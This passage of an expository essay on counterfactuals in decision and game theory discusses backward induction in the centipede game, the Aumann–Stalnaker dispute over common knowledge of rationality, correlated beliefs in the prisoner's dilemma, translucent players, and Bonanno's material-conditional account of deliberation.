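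People seem to do something like this effortlessly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows they will take the $10 and asks what would happen if they took the $5. The person may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but still expects to end up with $5, so the absurdity does no harm. A formal agent can hold equally absurd beliefs about the $10 and never find out they are wrong.

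Demski and Garrabrant also point out that Leong's solution assumes the world is already divided into an agent and an environment with a hole where different agents could go. We make this division before we write 10 − 5p. It is easy for someone who states the problem from outside, but they think it is most of the work. An agent inside the world has to find the edges of the hole for itself, and if the world contains a predictor or a copy of its program, the agent may need to find several holes.

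## What a player would do at a point the game never reaches

In a game, what a player would gain from a move often depends on how the next player would respond. A chess player may leave a pawn alone because, if she took it, her opponent would take her rook. The loss of the rook never happens, but it is her reason for leaving the pawn. Game theorists therefore define a strategy as a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the plan itself prevents the game from reaching.

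### A game with three moves

The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) discusses versions of different lengths, including one with three moves. In that version, Ann makes the first and third moves and Bob the second. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
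|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move:

1. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so she would stop.
2. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he went on, Ann would stop at move 3 and he would get 3, so he would stop.
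3. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she went on, Bob would stop at move 2 and she would get 1, so she stops.

Ann ends the game at once, although both players would have been better off at move 3. She does this because of what Bob would do at move 2, which he would do because of what she would do at move 3, but the game never reaches either move.

### If Ann goes on

Suppose Bob was sure that Ann was rational and would stop, and she goes on. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, consider the same situation in a similar game. They say Bob must conclude either that Ann made a mistake or that she doesn't have the beliefs about him that backward induction assumes. Either way, the players' rationality was not common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

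What Bob should do depends on the probability q that Ann would go on again at move 3. He gets 4 by stopping. Going on is worth

6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q,

which is more than 4 if q is greater than one third.

If Ann merely slipped, she is as rational as Bob thought and will probably stop at move 3, so q is close to 0 and Bob should stop. This is like a point counterfactual, in which a person acts out of character once and her character stays the same. But her move may instead show that she doesn't think ahead, or that she enjoys keeping a game going. She may then go on at move 3 as well, and Bob may do better by going on too. This is like a timeless counterfactual, in which we change the agent to fit the choice.

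Bob should also consider that Ann may have had a good reason for going on. If r is her confidence that he will go on, then going on at move 1 and stopping at move 3 is worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r to her. If r is greater than one third, that is more than the 2 she gets by stopping at once. So a rational Ann might go on because she hopes Bob will take her for someone who always goes on. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar point with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends went crazy at once.

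If Ann had a reason of this kind, she will stop at move 3, and Bob should stop now. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view is that backward induction follows when rational players have a common "strong belief" in rationality, which they keep until they learn something that contradicts it. Going on at move 1 doesn't contradict Ann's rationality, since she could have hoped that Bob would go on too.

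The parallel with point and timeless counterfactuals is imperfect. Once Bob has to move, he is explaining something Ann actually did, and one of the explanations is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats this as a question about how players should revise their beliefs. Ann faces the counterfactual question before she moves, when she asks what Bob would think if she went on. The kind of person Ann is also matters here because it affects her later move, whereas in Newcomb's problem it affected an earlier prediction. Because Bob can't see what kind of person she is, we could change only her choice and keep her perfectly rational, and he might still conclude that she isn't.

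### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann said that common knowledge of "substantive rationality" implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then said that it does not. Each had a correct proof, and they seemed to be using the same definitions. Aumann had published his theorem in 1995, and Stalnaker had argued the opposite in 1996.

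A player is substantively rational if they would choose rationally at every point where they might have to move, including points they know the game won't reach. In Aumann's framework, a choice is rational unless the player knows of another that would give them a higher payoff from that point on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the theorem in these terms. In the centipede game, the proof follows the three steps above. Ann would be rational at move 3, so she would stop there. Bob knows this, so he would stop at move 2, and Ann knows that.

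Critics object that the argument depends on what would happen if Ann went on, but if she did, the players' rationality would no longer be common knowledge, and Bob would have no basis for predicting move 3. Aumann thinks this objection is unsound, and he also gives a proof for the centipede game that avoids it. The proof requires only "material" rationality, which means choosing rationally at the points the game actually reaches. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that both players will do so. If the game reached move 3, Ann would stop there. Bob could work this out at move 2, and going on would get him 3 instead of 4, so the game can't get past move 2. Ann can work that out too, and going on would get her 1 instead of 2, so she stops at move 1.

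This proof doesn't establish what Bob should do if Ann goes on. It also doesn't extend to every game, and even in the centipede game it works only if we judge the players by what they know when they move. Aumann describes a case in which Bob can't tell at the start which of two strategies Ann has. One is to go on and then stop at move 3. The other is to stop at once, though she would go on at move 3 if she got there. Bob does better by stopping against the first strategy and by going on against the second. Given what he knows at the start, it is therefore not irrational for him to go on, even though the only reason to do so is a choice that Ann would never get to make. But if he has to move, he knows that she has the first strategy, so he should stop.

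Pacuit and Roy illustrate Stalnaker's theorem with a game in which the players want the same thing and move in the same order as before.

| How the game ends | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, everybody goes on and each player gets 3. But suppose Ann stops at move 1, Bob would stop at move 2, Ann would go on at move 3, and all this is common knowledge. Ann is right to stop, since going on would get her only 1. She would also be right to go on at move 3. Whether Bob's strategy is rational depends on how we read the counterfactual.

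On Aumann's reading, we judge Bob's strategy by what he actually knows. He knows that Ann would go on at move 3, so he would get 3 by going on and only 1 by stopping. His strategy is irrational, and the case isn't a counterexample. On Stalnaker's reading, we ask what Bob would believe if the game reached move 2. Ann would have done something he was certain she wouldn't do, and he might no longer be sure about move 3. If he thought she might stop there and leave them both with nothing, he would not know that going on was better. Both players are then rational, and this is common knowledge, but they get 2 each instead of 3.

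Bob has to be very suspicious for this to happen. Let d be the probability he would give to Ann's stopping at move 3. Going on would be worth 3(1 − d) to him, which is less than 1 only if d is greater than two thirds. He would have to think that Ann, who has just passed up 2, is likely to choose 0 over 3. It would be more natural to conclude that she was aiming for the 3. But Stalnaker's theorem requires only one consistent case, and the definition of rationality doesn't restrict what Bob may conclude from a surprise.

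Halpern traces the disagreement to this counterfactual and gives a model in which both theorems hold. For each state of the players' strategies and beliefs, and each point in the game, a function selects the closest state in which the game reaches that point. Pacuit and Roy list his conditions on the function, which are roughly:

1. The game does reach the point in the selected state.
2. If the game already reaches the point in the original state, the function selects that state.
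3. From that point on, the players have the same strategies in both states.
4. Any way of playing from that point on that a player considers possible in the selected state is one that the player already considered possible in the original state.

Stalnaker's theorem holds if we require only the first three conditions, and adding the fourth gives Aumann's. The fourth condition lets players rule out more possibilities after a surprise, but not reconsider any they had already ruled out. Bob violates it in the example, because at move 2 he considers it possible that Ann would stop at move 3, which he had ruled out.

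The third condition makes both readings resemble point counterfactuals, since Ann's first move changes but what she would do later stays the same. The readings differ only in whether Bob may come to believe that she is a different kind of player. In 1996, Dov Samet represented such hypothetical knowledge with a rule that maps what a player knows to what the player would know under a given hypothesis. Halpern says that his own selection functions can also represent this knowledge.

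*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists other theorists who think that common knowledge of rationality is problematic or even inconsistent in games with successive moves, and some who think that the standard models leave something out. Halpern's analysis makes the dispute between Aumann and Stalnaker easier to judge because it shows that Aumann's conclusion needs the fourth condition as an extra assumption. Knowing that a player is rational doesn't guarantee that you would still think so if they surprised you.

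### When both players choose at once

If the players choose at the same time, neither sees the other do anything surprising. Bonanno uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for you:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists usually hold the other player's choice fixed when they ask what you would get by choosing differently. Defecting is then better by 1 whatever the other player does. Hyun Song Shin, one of the few to state the counterfactuals explicitly, made it an axiom that the other player's choice stays fixed. Stalnaker's reason for holding it fixed was that the players choose independently, so one player's choice can't influence what the other believes or does.

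Bonanno points out that this restricts what players may believe. Suppose a choice is rational if it is best given your preferences and beliefs. If you believe that the other player will do whatever you do, you expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is rational. Anyone who disagrees has to say that the belief itself is irrational.

It would be irrational to think that your choice causes the other player's, but a common cause could link the two choices. Game theorists already accept such links between other people's choices. In Aumann's example, a player expects two others to act alike because they went to the same business school, although neither affects the other. Wolfgang Spohn's theory allows the same kind of link between your own choice and your opponent's. Bonanno concludes that the belief in matching choices may be farfetched but isn't necessarily irrational.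 A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that predicting is different from choosing.

If we let a player's beliefs change along with the choice, we also have to say which beliefs we use to judge the choice. Eduardo Zambrano proposed using the beliefs the player would have had after choosing differently. In one of Bonanno's examples, a woman chooses B, certain that it will give her 0 and that A would have given her 1. If she had chosen A, she would have had a different belief about her opponent, under which A gives her 2 and B gives her 4. B is therefore rational by Zambrano's test. This is hard to accept, because the test judges her choice by beliefs she doesn't have.

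### Players who may give themselves away

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop the assumption that a change of plan stays hidden. They describe two firms that can each sue the other. Suing brings a reward r, and being sued costs a penalty p. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision leaks with probability ε. Suppose one firm believes that the other will sue if it hears of a planned lawsuit, but not otherwise. The first firm then expects r − εp from suing and 0 from not suing, so it should not sue if εp is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, a leak probability just over 5 percent is enough to make suing a bad choice.

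Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to individuals, whose faces may reveal their guilt. They consider a player who intends to cooperate and believes that:

- the other player will cooperate with probability β if nothing gives the first player away;
- if the first player switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and will then defect.

With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating is worth 2β. After a switch to defecting, the other player cooperates only if they were going to and didn't notice, which has a probability of β(1 − α). So

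EU(defect) = 3β(1 − α) + 1 − β(1 − α) = 1 + 2β(1 − α).

Cooperating is better if 2β is greater than this, which simplifies to

α > 1/(2β).

If you are certain that the other player will otherwise cooperate, you should cooperate when the chance of detection is above one half. If β is 0.8, the chance has to be above 62.5 percent. If β is one half or less, no chance of detection is high enough.

Suppose that cooperating lowers your payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Capraro and Halpern show that cooperating is rational when αβb > c. (Our table has b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.) With the million-dollar payoffs of the earlier dilemma between agents running the same computation, αβ need only be slightly more than 0.001. But α is zero if the other agent is light years away.

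A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning. You change your mind, your face shows it, and the other player reacts, so every cause comes before its effect and the past stays the same. Translucency therefore gives a reason to cooperate without a timeless counterfactual, but only if the other player can still react.

The formal theory of Halpern and Pass is more permissive. A function gives the state that would result if a player switched strategy in a given state, and the other players' strategies may differ in the resulting state. Suppose everyone is rational, everyone would still believe the others are rational whatever strategy they themselves switched to, and so on. The theory then excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, and it repeats this test on the strategies that remain. In our table, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting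 can yield as little as 1, so cooperating survives. Defecting survives too. If we require the other players' strategies and beliefs to stay the same, we get the standard theory, and only defecting survives.

Fourny (2017) studies the extreme case of perfectly transparent players, and illustrates it with a planet of telepaths from *Star Trek*.

People seem to overestimate how transparent they are. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and others in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more money and drop less litter. They suggest that people learn to expect some transparency in everyday life and bring this expectation into anonymous experiments, where it is arguably out of place. Their formula also fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is higher. But this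 is weak evidence for translucency, because we would expect the same from people who care about one another.

### Deliberating without counterfactuals

All these theories assume that a player has to consider what would happen if they made a choice they won't actually make. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that someone who is still deciding needs only the simple "if" of formal logic, where "if I do this, that will happen" means "either I won't do this or that will happen".

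His example is a hotel guest in Italy who wants a hot shower. One tap has no label and the other is marked "c", which the guest takes to mean "cold", although it stands for *caldo*, or "hot". Before choosing, he considers two worlds possible. In one, he turns the unlabelled tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the marked tap and gets cold water. "If I turn the unlabelled tap, I'll get hot water" is true in both worlds, because in the second he doesn't turn that tap. "If I turn the unlabelled tap, I'll get cold water" is false in the first. So he believes only the first conditional, and given his beliefs, it is rational to turn the unlabelled tap.

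This works because Bonanno assumes that people consider every available action possible while they are deciding. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 went wrong when it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, which made every conditional about taking the $10 true. Bonanno's assumption rules out such knowledge until the agent has chosen.

Bonanno also assumes that the guest's beliefs about the plumbing don't depend on which tap the guest supposes he will turn. This assumption rules out the belief that B2 will be empty if you take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the belief that the other player will do whatever you do in the prisoner's dilemma. It therefore has the same effect as the point reading. Bonanno doesn't need to rank possible worlds, because his model already contains a table of what each action leads to in each set of circumstances. One of his reviewers remarked that we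 could read such a table as a list of counterfactuals.

Bonanno defends the second assumption with a case that he adapts from Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he doesn't want to die. He is sure that he isn't one and is inclined to press. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally sure, along with a few of the other people. If 1 percent of people are psychopaths and 4 percent of the rest are this confident, the chance that Paul is a psychopath is

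0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04),

or about 20 percent, and he decides not to press. The friend adds that every psychopath in the study pressed a fake button. Paul's new decision now seems to show that he isn't a psychopath, so he wants to press again. Bonanno infers that people who are deciding shouldn't treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence.

The example doesn't quite support this. The psychopaths in the study pressed because they were sure they weren't psychopaths, and they didn't know what Paul now knows. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how a psychopath would act after hearing about the study, so Paul has no good reason to change his mind the second time.

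Bonanno accepts that counterfactuals are needed again once the choice is made. When the guest knows that he will turn the unlabelled tap, "if I turn the marked tap, I'll get hot water" and "if I turn the marked tap, I'll get cold water" are both true in the logical sense. To explain his choice, he has to say that he would have got cold water from the marked tap. Bonanno treats this as a restatement of what the guest believed before he chose. That is plausible if nothing has surprised the guest since.

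In the centipede game, however, Bob's difficulty begins when Ann surprises him by continuing at move 1. Bonanno's first assumption keeps a player's own choices open but not other people's, so Bob could have been certain that Ann would stop there. If he was, he considered no world possible in which the game reached move 2. Any simple conditional about what Ann will do after that was vacuously true for him, so restating his earlier beliefs wouldn't help. Stalnaker's 1996 paper, *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, holds that deliberation requires reasoning even about situations the agent knows will never arise.

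In other work, Bonanno models such games using only the moves players actually make and their beliefs when they make them. Before Ann chooses, she considers it possible that she will go on and that Bob will then stop, so these beliefs are enough for her to decide. But once she has stopped, asking whether she was right to do so means asking what Bob would have done at move 2.
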